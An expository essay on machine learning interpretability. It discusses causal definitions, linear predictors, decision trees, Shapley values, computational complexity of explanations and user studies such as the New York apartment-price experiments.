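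Cooper and colleagues recognised that randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would give the ideal evidence, but they ruled this out as unethical. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that only some would have access to the model's advice. Such a trial would measure how doctors' use of the model affects outcomes, which is the effect that matters to a hospital. The project also turned to better records in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used data on 2,287 patients from five institutions, including some whom doctors had treated at home. These data partly fill in the missing column of the table, but doctors had still decided who went home, presumably choosing the patients they expected to do well.

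### Understanding a model and understanding with it

In *ML Interpretability* (2022), the philosopher Tim Räz draws a distinction that fits these cases, between understanding a model and using a model to understand something about the world. He equates interpretability with the first and sets aside whether the model represents the world faithfully. A person has to grasp the function f, for instance by changing an input and observing how the output changes, or by anticipating roughly how the function will behave. In the terms used here, she has to know the effects on the prediction.

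Räz applies the distinction to an objection from Lipton, who pointed out that the weights of a linear model can depend sensitively on which features the analyst includes. For example, adding a feature for having a cold to the aspirin formula changes the weight on aspirin from positive to negative. Räz accepts that this is a serious problem, but he classes it as a problem of understanding with the model. A reader can understand both formulas, and she will be confused only if she takes both weights as measurements of what aspirin does.

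In a later chapter, *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) makes the distinction more exact by asking what an explanation is meant to explain. Supervised learning involves a system in the world, a dataset drawn from it, a fitting procedure, a model, and the function the model computes. An explanation of the function, the model or the fitting procedure gives understanding of the model. An explanation of the data or the system gives understanding with the model, if it draws on the model in some way. For example, the negative weight on asthma explains why a particular asthmatic got a low risk score, which is a fact about the function. Why fewer asthmatics died is a question about hospitals, and the weight is then part of what needs explaining.

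Philosophers disagree about how much understanding the world through a model depends on understanding the model. Räz reports that Emily Sullivan thinks people already understand machine learning models well enough to learn about the world with them, and that he and Claus Beisbart have disputed this. The pneumonia case does not settle the disagreement, but it shows that understanding a model is not enough to understand the world. The researchers could easily read the asthma rule but still had to ask the doctors what it meant.

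### A refused loan

Räz's later chapter also considers people who receive an unwelcome decision. They may ask which inputs close to their own would have led to a different one. Researchers use the term algorithmic recourse for finding such changes and recommending them. Consider an invented lender that approves applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 75%, using this formula:

predicted chance of repayment (%) = 30 + monthly income in hundreds of dollars + 2 × years in current job + 8 × landline

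The last feature is 1 for applicants who have a landline telephone and 0 for those who don't. An applicant who earns $3,000 a month, has been in her job for four years and has no landline gets 30 + 30 + 8 + 0 = 68%, and the lender refuses her. Under this formula, if she installs a landline, her prediction rises to 76% and she gets the loan.

Getting a landline can raise a loan applicant's predicted chance of repaying without improving her actual chance. In the lender's past data, people with landlines may have repaid more often because they had settled addresses, and getting a landline does not make anyone settled. The extra bill could even make repayment harder. Haufe and colleagues use a loan example to criticise the usual assumption that a recommended change, such as a higher salary, will affect the real outcome as well as the model's output. They consider it irresponsible to base recommendations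 about the outcome on what changes the output. The problem is even clearer when a model predicts a genetic condition from behaviour that the condition causes, because treating the behaviour would lower the prediction without affecting the condition.

The loan formula also shows that changing an input is different from changing the corresponding quantity in a person's life. In the formula, an extra $700 a month would raise the applicant's prediction to 75%. But if she has to change employers to earn it, her years in the job drop to zero and her prediction becomes 30 + 37 + 0 + 0 = 67%, one point lower than before the raise. The weight on income is correct for a change in income alone, but she may not be able to change her income without changing other inputs. Even to predict her new score, she would need to know how income and job tenure affect each other in the world.

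Applicants and lenders care about different effects. An applicant who only wants the loan needs to know what affects the prediction, and the reasons that American lenders must give for denying credit concern the factors they scored. The lender cares about what happens after the prediction, which is whether the loan is repaid. If enough applicants install landlines to pass, having one will no longer indicate a settled address, and the lender's predictions will become less accurate.

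### A dilemma for the causal definition

These cases are a problem for definitions of interpretability based on cause and effect. If the effects are effects on the prediction, every deterministic program has them. The word "cause" then doesn't distinguish a large network from the barometer formula, and the definition depends entirely on whether people can read the relations.

A defender of the definition can accept this, because readability is hard to achieve and the word "cause" still specifies what people should be able to read, namely the answers to what-if questions about the output. But the definition then requires less than its wording suggests, because a person could meet it completely and still know nothing about what causes storms, deaths or defaults.

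If the effects are instead effects on the outcome, a readable formula does not guarantee that a reader can learn them from it. Imagine two towns. In the first, colds lead people to take aspirin, as in the survey. In the second, aspirin causes colds, and everything else about the survey is the same, including every number in its table. An analyst who fits the one-feature formula gets 0.13 + 0.22 × aspirin in both towns, so she cannot tell from the formula which town she is in. About 19% of people in each town have headaches, but banning aspirin would raise that to 23% in the first town and lower it to 13% in the second.

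A neural network fitted to data from a randomised experiment can estimate a treatment's effect well, even if nobody can read its parameters. Whether a model is right about real effects depends on how the data arose and what the analyst assumed. A weight therefore equals a real effect only if the data arose in a suitable way and the assumptions hold.

Readability and background knowledge can together lead people to real causes, as in the pneumonia project at its best. Caruana and colleagues say that their models offer a window into the data and raise questions for further investigation. They also warn that it is tempting to interpret such models causally, although the models rest on correlation. On this view, a readable model helps people find causes in the world without containing them, which is useful but weaker than what the second reading requires.

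Most of the definitions require only causes of the prediction. Those from Miller, Moraffah and colleagues, and the work on inference equivariance all concern the model's own decisions or outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim keep causality in the real system separate, and Murdoch and colleagues do not require it. Only Johnson's definition, with its example of noise and hearing loss, clearly requires causes of the outcome.

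The claim that linear predictors are interpretable also requires the first reading. Under the second reading, the same aspirin formula would be uninterpretable in the first town and interpretable in the second town, so its interpretability would not depend on its linear form.

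## Why a linear predictor counts as interpretable

Linear predictors have a strong claim to be interpretable if the effects in question are effects on the prediction. This assumes that a person can read cause and effect from a model if she can tell what a change in each feature does to the prediction. In a linear predictor, she can tell this from the feature's weight alone. The features' contributions and the intercept add up to the whole output.

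The blood-pressure formula, 90 + 0.5 × age + 2 × salt, replaces all 1,400 rows of the lookup table with three numbers. The prediction for the 50-year-old who eats 8 grams of salt a day is 90 + 25 + 16 = 131. A person ten years older who eats three grams less gets a prediction 1 mmHg lower, because 10 × 0.5 − 3 × 2 = −1. A reader can find this difference without calculating either prediction.

A contribution is always relative to a starting point. Salt contributes 16 mmHg for this person relative to someone who eats none, and 4 mmHg relative to someone who eats 6 grams, though the weight is 2 in both cases.

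### Properties that make linear models readable

Räz lists four properties that give linear models their reputation for being interpretable. First, their geometry is simple. The graph of the blood-pressure formula over age and salt, for example, is a flat, tilted sheet. With more features the sheet becomes a hyperplane, which nobody can draw, but Räz doubts that this alone makes a model unreadable. Second, their parameters have an intuitive meaning, because each weight is how strongly a feature counts in the calculation. Third, they are additive, so no feature alters the effect of another. Fourth, the same change in a feature always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the feature's starting value.

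Of these properties, only constant change is unique to linear models, and it lets a reader infer the whole function from its behaviour in one place. Suppose she can use the blood-pressure model only through a web form, but knows that it is linear. She enters 50 years and 8 grams and gets 131. Then 51 years and 8 grams gives 131.5, and 50 years and 9 grams gives 133. From these three answers she can work out both weights and the intercept, and so every other prediction.

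*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses different criteria. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The blood-pressure formula meets both criteria because it has only two multiplications, two additions and familiar features. Other linear predictors meet only one. A predictor with 5,000 familiar features may be decomposable, although nobody would work through it by hand. If a predictor has three features called x1, x2 and x3, it is easy to calculate, but the reader doesn't know what the features represent.

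Lipton adds a criterion for the training procedure, which he calls algorithmic transparency. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on a new dataset, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. Lipton considers linear models uncontroversially better in this respect, though the guarantee does not help anyone understand the fitted model.

### Why constant effects require a linear function

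A short derivation shows why no other kind of function has constant effects. Suppose that raising a feature xj by any amount t changes the prediction by wj × t, whatever the current values of xj and the other features. Start with every feature at zero and write b for the prediction there. Raising the first feature to x1 adds w1x1. Raising the second feature to x2 then adds w2x2, just as it would have done before the first feature moved. Once all n features have reached their values, the prediction is

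f(x) = b + w1x1 + ... + wnxn

and this is the definition of a linear predictor. For the 50-year-old, the steps lead from 90 to 115 to 131. If salt goes first, they lead from 90 to 106 to 131.

The assumption has to cover changes of every size. If the blood-pressure formula also included a wave that repeated with every gram of salt and rose and fell 5 mmHg around zero, one more gram would still add exactly 2 mmHg from any starting point. But a quarter of a gram could add 5.5 mmHg or subtract 4.5, depending on the starting point. For features that take only whole-number values, such as a count of prior offences, it is enough that each one-unit change has a constant effect. Räz makes the equivalent point in calculus, that only linear models have constant derivatives everywhere.

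Therefore, only a linear predictor lets people use one number per feature to work out how any change to the features would change the prediction. A linear predictor may still be inaccurate.

### An interaction between age and salt

Now replace the running example by a formula in which age and salt interact:

predicted blood pressure = 90 + 0.5 × age + 0.04 × age × salt

For the 50-year-old who eats 8 grams, this gives 90 + 25 + 16 = 131, the same as before. But one more gram of salt now adds 1 mmHg at the age of 25, 2 at 50 and 3 at 75, so no single number describes the effect of salt on the prediction. If the patients' average age is 50, the average effect is 2 mmHg per gram, twice the effect at 25. The 0.5 is also now the effect of a year of age only for people who eat no salt. For people who eat 8 grams, a year adds 0.82 mmHg.

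The contributions no longer add up either. For the 50-year-old, setting salt to zero lowers the prediction by 16 mmHg. Setting age to zero lowers it by 41, because the product of age and salt disappears too. The prediction is only 41 above the intercept, but the two reductions sum to 57 because both include the 16 from the product.

The formula is still readable. Someone who knows a little algebra can see that each gram adds 0.04 mmHg per year of age, and this rule covers every case. Constant effects are therefore enough to make a formula readable, but they are not required. Formulas become harder to read as the number of possible interactions grows. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and a reader who wants to know the effect of one feature has to find every term that contains it.

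### Trees, additive models and a small network

Decision trees are also considered readable, but Räz argues that people understand them differently. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in the same final group the same prediction. For example, a tree might predict 128 for people under 60 who eat less than 10 grams of salt, and 136 for people under 60 who eat more. For older people, it might predict 140 below 6 grams and 152 above. For a 50-year-old, going from 8 to 9 grams then leaves the prediction unchanged, while going above 10 grams raises it by 8.

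A tree's behavior in one region provides no information about its behavior elsewhere, so the reader has to start from the whole division into groups and work down, whereas with a linear predictor she can start from a single feature and work up. Räz concludes that these are two paradigms of interpretability with almost no overlap. The only functions in both families are constants, which give everybody the same prediction.

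Trees are also readable only while they are small. A tree that grows without limit can reproduce any finite dataset perfectly. Lipton points out that a tree's size may grow much faster than the time needed to reach one prediction. If every path has ten yes-or-no questions, a reader can follow any single case in a minute, but the tree may have 1,024 final groups.

An additive model, as in the later pneumonia study, replaces each weight by a curve:

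f(x) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn)

Suppose the curve for salt is flat up to 5 grams and then rises by 3 mmHg per gram. The effect of one more gram depends on how much salt a person already eats, but not on age. The reader needs a plot for each feature instead of the single number a linear predictor would need, but she can still study each plot separately.

Räz also discusses MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), which adds up bent lines of the form max(0, x − t) and products of such lines. The small neural network uses the same nonlinear step, "max", but each of its units applies it to a mixture of age and salt, whereas each bent line in MARS involves one named feature, such as salt above 5 grams.

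The small network from the beginning can be written as four linear predictors, one for each combination of active and inactive units.

| Units above zero | Predicted blood pressure |
|---|---|
| A and B | 82 + 0.1 × age + 5.5 × salt |
| A only | 90 + 0.5 × age + 1.5 × salt |
| B only | 112 − 0.4 × age + 4 × salt |
| Neither | 120 |

A reader needs these four formulas and a way to tell which one applies. That is manageable for two units. Fifty units have about 10^15 combinations, and although many may never occur, nobody could read the rest.

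Räz draws four dimensions of interpretability from such comparisons. A model becomes less interpretable as the number of features grows, as the model gets larger, as the effects of single features become less linear, and as interactions between features become more complex. Deep networks do badly on all four. Linear predictors always do well on linearity and interactions, but they do well on the number of features and model size only if they are small.

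### Probabilities and the logistic link

Logistic regression, the common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, is linear on a different scale. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and logistic regression sets

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + w1x1 + ... + wnxn

If a feature has a weight of 0.7, each additional unit adds 0.7 to the logarithm of the odds. This multiplies the odds by about 2 (e^0.7) for everybody, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability.

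| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 18.12 | 0.95 |

The same weight adds one percentage point for a person at very low risk and 17 for a person at even odds. The other features determine a person's starting probability, so they also determine how much this feature changes it, even though the formula contains no products of features. The argument that linear predictors are interpretable therefore applies fully to readers who think in odds. Readers who think in probabilities can still see the direction of each effect, but they need the starting probability and the conversion between odds and probabilities to find its size.

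Lenders have chosen logistic regression for its readability despite this extra step. Lipton cites a technical report by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trains credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The models' features include ranges of an applicant's average account age, debt ratio and number of late payments. If each range has its own weight, the result is an additive model with a step function for each original quantity.

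### Feature attributions in the linear case

Feature attribution methods score each feature's importance to a prediction, and analysts often apply them to models they cannot read. For a linear predictor, the common methods return the weights, or simple multiples of them.

One method uses the gradient, which is the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature at the case in question. For a linear predictor, the slope with respect to xj is wj in every case. In the formula with the interaction, the slope for salt is 1 for a person of 25 and 3 for a person of 75. Researchers who study image-recognition networks display these slopes as maps of the pixels that would most influence the output. Lipton warns that these maps are purely local, because moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

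Shapley values, an idea from game theory, take more work. They measure how much the expected prediction changes when one learns the value of a feature, averaged over all orders in which one could learn the features. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, give the score of feature i as

φi = ΣS [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S ranges over all sets of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction among cases that share this person's values for the features in S.

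If the features are statistically independent, learning xi simply replaces its average, μi, by its actual value. In a linear predictor this changes the expected prediction by wi(xi − μi), whichever other features are already known. Every term of the sum contains this same difference, and the fractions in front add up to 1, so

φi = wi(xi − μi)

A feature's Shapley value measures how far the feature has moved a prediction from the average, while its weight measures how much a further change in the feature would move it. Suppose the average person is 40 and eats 6 grams of salt, which gives an average prediction of 122. For the 50-year-old who eats 8 grams, the Shapley values are 0.5 × 10 = 5 for age and 2 × 2 = 4 for salt. They add up to 9, the difference between this person's prediction of 131 and the average. Someone who eats exactly 6 grams has a Shapley value of zero for salt, although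 another gram would still raise their prediction by 2.

If the features are not independent, the scores can be misleading even for a linear predictor. Suppose a model uses only salt, 90 + 2 × salt, and 50-year-olds eat 7 grams on average, against 6 in the whole population. Learning that a person is 50 raises the expected prediction from 102 to 104. Age therefore gets a score of 1 when averaged over the two possible orders, although the model does not use age. An analyst can avoid this by filling in unknown features from the whole population, regardless of what she already knows about the person. This amounts to an intervention on the model's inputs, and it gives wi(xi − μi) whether or not the features are independent. Bassan and colleagues report that practical tools commonly assume independence, which has the same result.

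### Explanations that a computer can find quickly

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks precise enough to prove or refute. They chose several questions a person might ask about a model's decision and determined how hard each is to answer for different kinds of model. A question counts as easy if the work needed to answer it grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. It counts as hard if a fast method for answering it would also solve a large family of problems for which most experts think no fast method exists.

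The models here take yes-or-no features and return a yes or a no. For example, a hypothetical lender might give 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for having no late payments and 1 for having a landline, and approve anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant who has everything except the landline scores 9 and is approved.

At least two changes are needed to turn her approval into a refusal. Without the job she still passes with 5 points, but without the job and the home she has 2 and fails. The job and the home are also enough for approval whatever her other features are, since together they are worth 7 points, and no single feature would be enough. We can find both answers by sorting the features by their points and starting from the top. This works because no feature's points depend on the others, a property Räz calls additivity. In a network, one change can alter the effect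 of another, so a program may have to search through combinations.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the comparison to questions about all possible cases at once. The table combines both sets of results.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse one decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set of features that guarantees one decision | Easy | Hard | Hard |
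| Whether a given set guarantees one decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Number of ways to complete a partial application that lead to approval | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Whether a given set determines the decision in every case | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set that determines the decision in every case | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The first three rows support the traditional ranking of linear models above networks. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) also supports it, finding that statements such as "you would have been refused even if you had owned a home" are easier to compute for linear classifiers than for networks with several layers.

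The remaining rows look worse for linear models, although they have an advantage in counting that the tie hides. Of the 16 possible applicants to the invented lender, 9 have enough points, which a reader can check by hand. With 60 features there are about 10^18 combinations, but a computer can still count the approvals quickly if the weights are small whole numbers, and it can find a good approximation for any weights. Barceló and colleagues show that neither shortcut works for networks, under the field's usual assumptions.

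The questions about every case are a more serious challenge. Bassan and colleagues present their result as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability, and they find that hidden layers don't change the complexity class of these questions. This seems to contradict Räz, for whom linear models are the ones that allow inference from one place to everywhere, because the two consider different outputs. Räz considers models with a numerical output, while the hardness arises when a threshold turns the sum into a decision.

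In a variant of the lender example, suppose the job, the home and the clean record are worth 4 points each and the landline 1, with a threshold of 6. Without the landline, applicants have 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and with it they have 1, 5, 9 or 13. The landline adds a point to the score but never changes a decision, because that point never carries anyone across the threshold. To discover this from the weights, you have to check which totals the other features can reach. With many features, this becomes the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem from which Bassan and colleagues derive their result.

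Bassan and colleagues trace the difficulty to the same source in their study of additive models. They prove that Shapley values are easy to compute for additive models with smooth curves and a numerical output, a group that includes linear predictors, but hard to compute once a threshold converts the output into a class. They also find that the landline problem disappears if features can vary continuously. A feature is then irrelevant to every decision only if its curve is zero throughout, so for a linear predictor one only has to check whether the feature's weight is zero.

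Results of this kind depend heavily on the exact question. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) relax the requirement that a set of features must determine the model's decision in every conceivable case. Instead, the set must preserve the model's decisions with a chosen average probability over a fixed dataset, and dropping any feature must lower the probability below that level. A computer can find such a set quickly for any model, including a neural network, while the corresponding explanation of a single decision remains hard to compute. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), which examines decision trees, rule lists and similar models, finds that some explanations take too much computation to be practical even for models whose logic is fully accessible.

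Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability. They note that their analysis concerns the worst case and depends on the choice of questions, and that most definitions of interpretability refer to people. The lookup table shows why that matters. Every question in the comparison is easy for a computer relative to the table's size, because a program can go through all the rows, but people can hardly read the table. The complexity results do support a narrower point about single decisions. Additivity lets a person with a list of weights find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, while for a network even a computer may struggle to find it.

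### Lipton's objections and Räz's reply

Lipton denies that linear models are strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models lose simulatability when they have enough features, and he thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very large linear model. The two-unit network, with its nine parameters, is quicker to work through than a weighted sum of 5,000 terms.

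Räz accepts the point about size but replies that it applies to every kind of model. He holds that interpretability comes in degrees and declines as features are added, and notes that analysts can counteract this by fitting sparse models, in which most weights are zero. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, likewise describe a continuum without clear thresholds, where a model's position depends on how much mental effort a user can sustain. Räz's reply seems right. On his view, a linear predictor is still more interpretable than a network with the same features, but linear form is not enough by itself to make a model interpretable.

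Lipton objects that the weights are fragile. In his example, a model may link flu vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Räz classes this as an objection to understanding the world with a model. It does not apply to the features' effects on the model's prediction.

His objection about engineered features is harder to answer. To match the accuracy of networks, linear models often need inputs that analysts construct from the raw data, whereas networks tend to use raw or lightly processed inputs. Lipton mentions his own earlier comparison, in which linear models could approach the performance of recurrent networks, which process data in sequence, only by losing decomposability. Räz classes this, too, as a problem of understanding with the model. But a reader who does not know what a feature means cannot say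 what changing it would involve, and this limits her understanding of the model itself.

The formula with the interaction becomes a linear predictor if an analyst defines a new feature z = age × salt and writes 90 + 0.5 × age + 0.04 × z. The weight on z is constant, but a reader who wants to know the effect of salt still has to separate z into age and salt. The last line of the small neural network, 120 + 5 × A + 8 × B, is also a linear predictor, with the units A and B as its features. Its weights give the exact effect of each of these units, and the contributions add up to the prediction, but a reader can't tell how salt affects the prediction until she has worked out what A and B are.

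## Whether people can read a linear model

A formula can be linear and still be hard to read, so the claim that people can read a particular one needs to be tested on people. Experimenters usually show participants a model and ask what it will predict for a given case, or how the prediction would change if one feature changed. Some also check whether participants notice when the model gets a case badly wrong.

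A review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives a simple measure for the first task:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people who see the weights answer correctly 70% of the time and people who don't see them answer correctly 60% of the time, the weights have a utility of 10 percentage points. The subtraction matters because people can often guess a model's output from common sense, such as a higher predicted price for a bigger apartment.

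### Units, rounding and the number of features

Because weights depend on units, analysts often normalise features before comparing them. They subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the average. If the standard deviation is 15 years for age and 3 grams for salt, the normalised weights in the blood-pressure formula are 7.5 and 6, so age matters slightly more. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* that people can then treat the size of a weight as a simple measure of the feature's importance.

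Normalising also has drawbacks. A cook understands "2 mmHg per gram" but probably not "6 mmHg per standard deviation". The normalised weight also depends on who is in the data. In a survey of students whose ages have a standard deviation of 3 years, the weight for age would fall to 1.5, even though the formula would give every student the same prediction as before.

Fitted weights are rarely round numbers like 0.5. For an experiment on apartment prices in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues replaced each fitted weight with a round number within a quarter of its standard error. The standard error is roughly how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. If the fitted weight for age is 0.4873 with a standard error of 0.08, this rule allows any number within 0.02 of it, so the analyst can write 0.5. The discarded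 digits were mostly noise, and dropping them changes the prediction for a 50-year-old by about 0.6 mmHg.

The number of features is harder to fix. A linear predictor of blood pressure might have 10,000 features, taken from laboratory tests, prescriptions and genetic markers. At five seconds per term, a person would need about 14 hours to calculate one prediction. But she could look up the weight for salt in a few seconds, and it would describe salt's effect on the prediction as exactly as it does in the short formula. So on the causal definition, the model is still readable one feature at a time.

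But she can't get an overview. She might try reading only the 20 largest weights. Suppose the features are independent and normalised, the top 20 have weights of 1, and the other 9,980 have weights of 0.05. The variance of the predictions is then 20 × 1² + 9,980 × 0.05², or about 45. The top 20 features account for only 20 of that, so she would miss the source of more than half the variation.

Even far fewer features can be hard to think about. Sharma and colleagues analyse a dataset on superconductors with 81 features, which are ten summary statistics for each of eight physical quantities, plus the number of elements in the material. One is the weighted geometric mean of electron affinity. A physicist knows what that is but would struggle to picture a material in which it rises while the other nine summaries of electron affinity stay the same.

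### What labels contribute

A short formula can also be hard to use if its columns have no names:

prediction = 90 + 0.5 × x1 + 2 × x2

A reader can still do the arithmetic and see that one more unit of x2 adds 2 to the prediction. In a literal sense, she has read every cause-effect relation between the inputs and the prediction. But she cannot tell whether 8 is a plausible value or what changing it would involve. If the pneumonia project had labeled asthma x2, the doctors would have had no reason to question its weight.

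Some people in AI safety go further and argue that deep learning is no less interpretable than models built from logic, probability or causal diagrams. If the three names in the diagram of colds, aspirin and headaches were replaced with random strings, a program would still calculate the same probabilities. On this view, interpreting a model means finding out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world. Recovering the names from the bare diagram would be the same kind of problem as working out what a unit in a neural network represents. Labels can even mislead in a way that a network's unnamed units don't, because a reader who sees the word "cold" assumes that the variable tracks colds, whether or not anyone has checked.

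One reply is that labels record where the data came from. If a nurse measured a patient's weight, the column name connects the numbers to that procedure, and without the name readers no longer know what process the model describes. Another is that a probability model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000. Defenders of the original argument can accept this, since their claim is about models of equal complexity. Both sides largely agree that a model with billions of parts would overwhelm its readers, even if every part were accurately described.

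These replies are especially strong for linear predictors, which have no internal quantities to name. Every label belongs to a feature that someone measured before the fitting began. The warning about labels still applies. If the column "daily grams of salt" contains answers to a questionnaire, its weight describes the effect of one more reported gram. A reader who trusts the label may not think to ask how people arrived at their answers.

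### Sparse models and scorecards

Analysts can shorten a formula by fitting a sparse model. A common method, the lasso, adds to the squared errors a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A feature that barely improves the fit then gets a weight of exactly zero.

Scoring systems are sparse models whose weights are small whole numbers, so that people can use them without a calculator. For example, a nurse might use one to decide whom to invite for a blood-pressure check.

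| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 2 |
| Has a parent with high blood pressure | 2 |
| Eats more than 8 grams of salt a day | 1 |
| Exercises every week | −1 |

The nurse invites anyone with at least 3 points. A woman of 65 who eats 9 grams of salt, exercises every week and has no parent with high blood pressure scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so she gets no invitation. She would get one if she stopped exercising. The nurse could memorise the whole model in a minute.

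An analyst could try to make such a card by fitting ordinary weights and rounding them, but this can ruin the model. Suppose three features each have a weight of 0.4 and the threshold is 1. A person with all three features scores 1.2 and passes. Rounded to whole numbers, every weight becomes zero and nobody passes. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin's supersparse linear integer models (2016) avoid the problem by searching among whole-number weights from the start. In simplified form, the search looks for the card with the lowest value of

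share of cases misclassified + C × number of non-zero weights

The analyst chooses C, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter card. If C is 0.01, a condition stays on the card only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Searching whole-number combinations takes a computer much longer than fitting an ordinary linear model. Ustun and Rudin worked with a sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital on a card to screen patients for sleep apnoea.

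A card like the nurse's is easy to read partly because it is crude. It adds two points when someone turns 60 and no more over the next thirty years.

Researchers often use the number of non-zero weights as a stand-in for readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) uses it to compare linear models with one another, because evaluations by people are subjective and hard to standardise. This assumes that each extra weight makes a model harder to read, which experiments can test.

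### Apartment prices in New York

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a model. Some participants had a model with two features:

predicted price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

Other participants had a model with eight features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, half saw the weights and half saw only the predictions. On the typical apartments, the two models gave the same predictions after rounding, so any difference in behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

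The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practising on ten apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for new ones, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions best, and people who saw eight did worse than those who saw none. The better guesses with two weights than with eight support sparse models, but the results also suggest that showing people a longer formula can be worse than letting them learn from examples.

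Seeing the weights did not lead people to use the model better. In their estimates for typical apartments, people who saw two weights deviated from the model's predictions as much as people who saw none of the eight. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

The experimenters also included an imaginary one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms. The two-feature formula gives $1,516,000 for it, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. People who saw the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated figure than people who did not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down by a factor of ten, produced the same result. In the third, with about 1,000 participants, people wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. It reappeared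 in the fourth, with 800 participants, except among those who saw a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment.

This result is awkward for the causal definition, because the people with two weights could read the model, and the weight of $350,000 per bathroom was the exact cause of the error, yet they failed to use it. The experimenters, however, saw from the same figure that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the test around that. Readable weights seem to help people who are looking for a flaw much more than people who are busy with another task. The doctors in the pneumonia project were looking for flaws once someone had shown them the asthma rule.

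All four experiments tested members of the public on the same kind of model and the same neighbourhood, so they cannot show how an estate agent or a statistician would behave. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a newer experiment on predicting demand for bikes, found a somewhat more favourable result. Participants who could see plots of each feature's effect had a mean error of 108.75, about 6% lower than the 115.90 of those with a black box. They may have learned from the plots how the features relate to demand. The experiment used additive models with curves, which readers take in by eye, so the result may not extend to lists of weights.

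### Worksheets, rules and weights

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks with one hidden layer of three units. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition test and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked through one model of each kind. The models had two to five features, named only a, b, c and so on, and returned a yes or a no. For the logistic regression and the network, participants filled in blanks on a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add. They then had to say, without the blanks, what the model would return if one input changed.

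| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing would give about 50% on each of the first two tasks. On the original input, the gap between logistic regression and the network could easily be due to chance, perhaps because the two worksheets were so similar. With enough guidance, people can carry out the arithmetic of any small model. The changed input is a better test of the causal definition because people have to work out how changing a feature affects the prediction. On that task, people did better with logistic regression than with the network, where they did no better than guessing.

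The result for logistic regression is still low. If everyone who could not work out the answer guessed, a score of 62% means that only about a quarter of participants worked it out, compared with just over half for trees. The task was short, since changing one input alters only one product in the sum. But the only requirement for participants was at least a high-school education, and Slack and colleagues suspect that some never understood the exercise. The study also shows that people can work out some answers with unlabelled columns. It does not show how much meaningful features would help, because Slack and colleagues removed the features' meaning to keep prior knowledge out of the results. They had also planned to test a model with ten features, but dropped it after pilot studies showed how long people took.

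Decision trees aren't always easier for people to use than linear models. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, using six measurements of each. Participants saw either the weights of a linear model or the rules of a decision tree, both of which imitated the network. For mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, people who could see the rules were right 79% of the time, against 66% for people who could see the weights. For wines, people who had to work from memory did better with weights, at 72% against 64%. When asked to reverse a wine's classification by changing one measurement, people succeeded in 44% of attempts with weights and 27% with rules.

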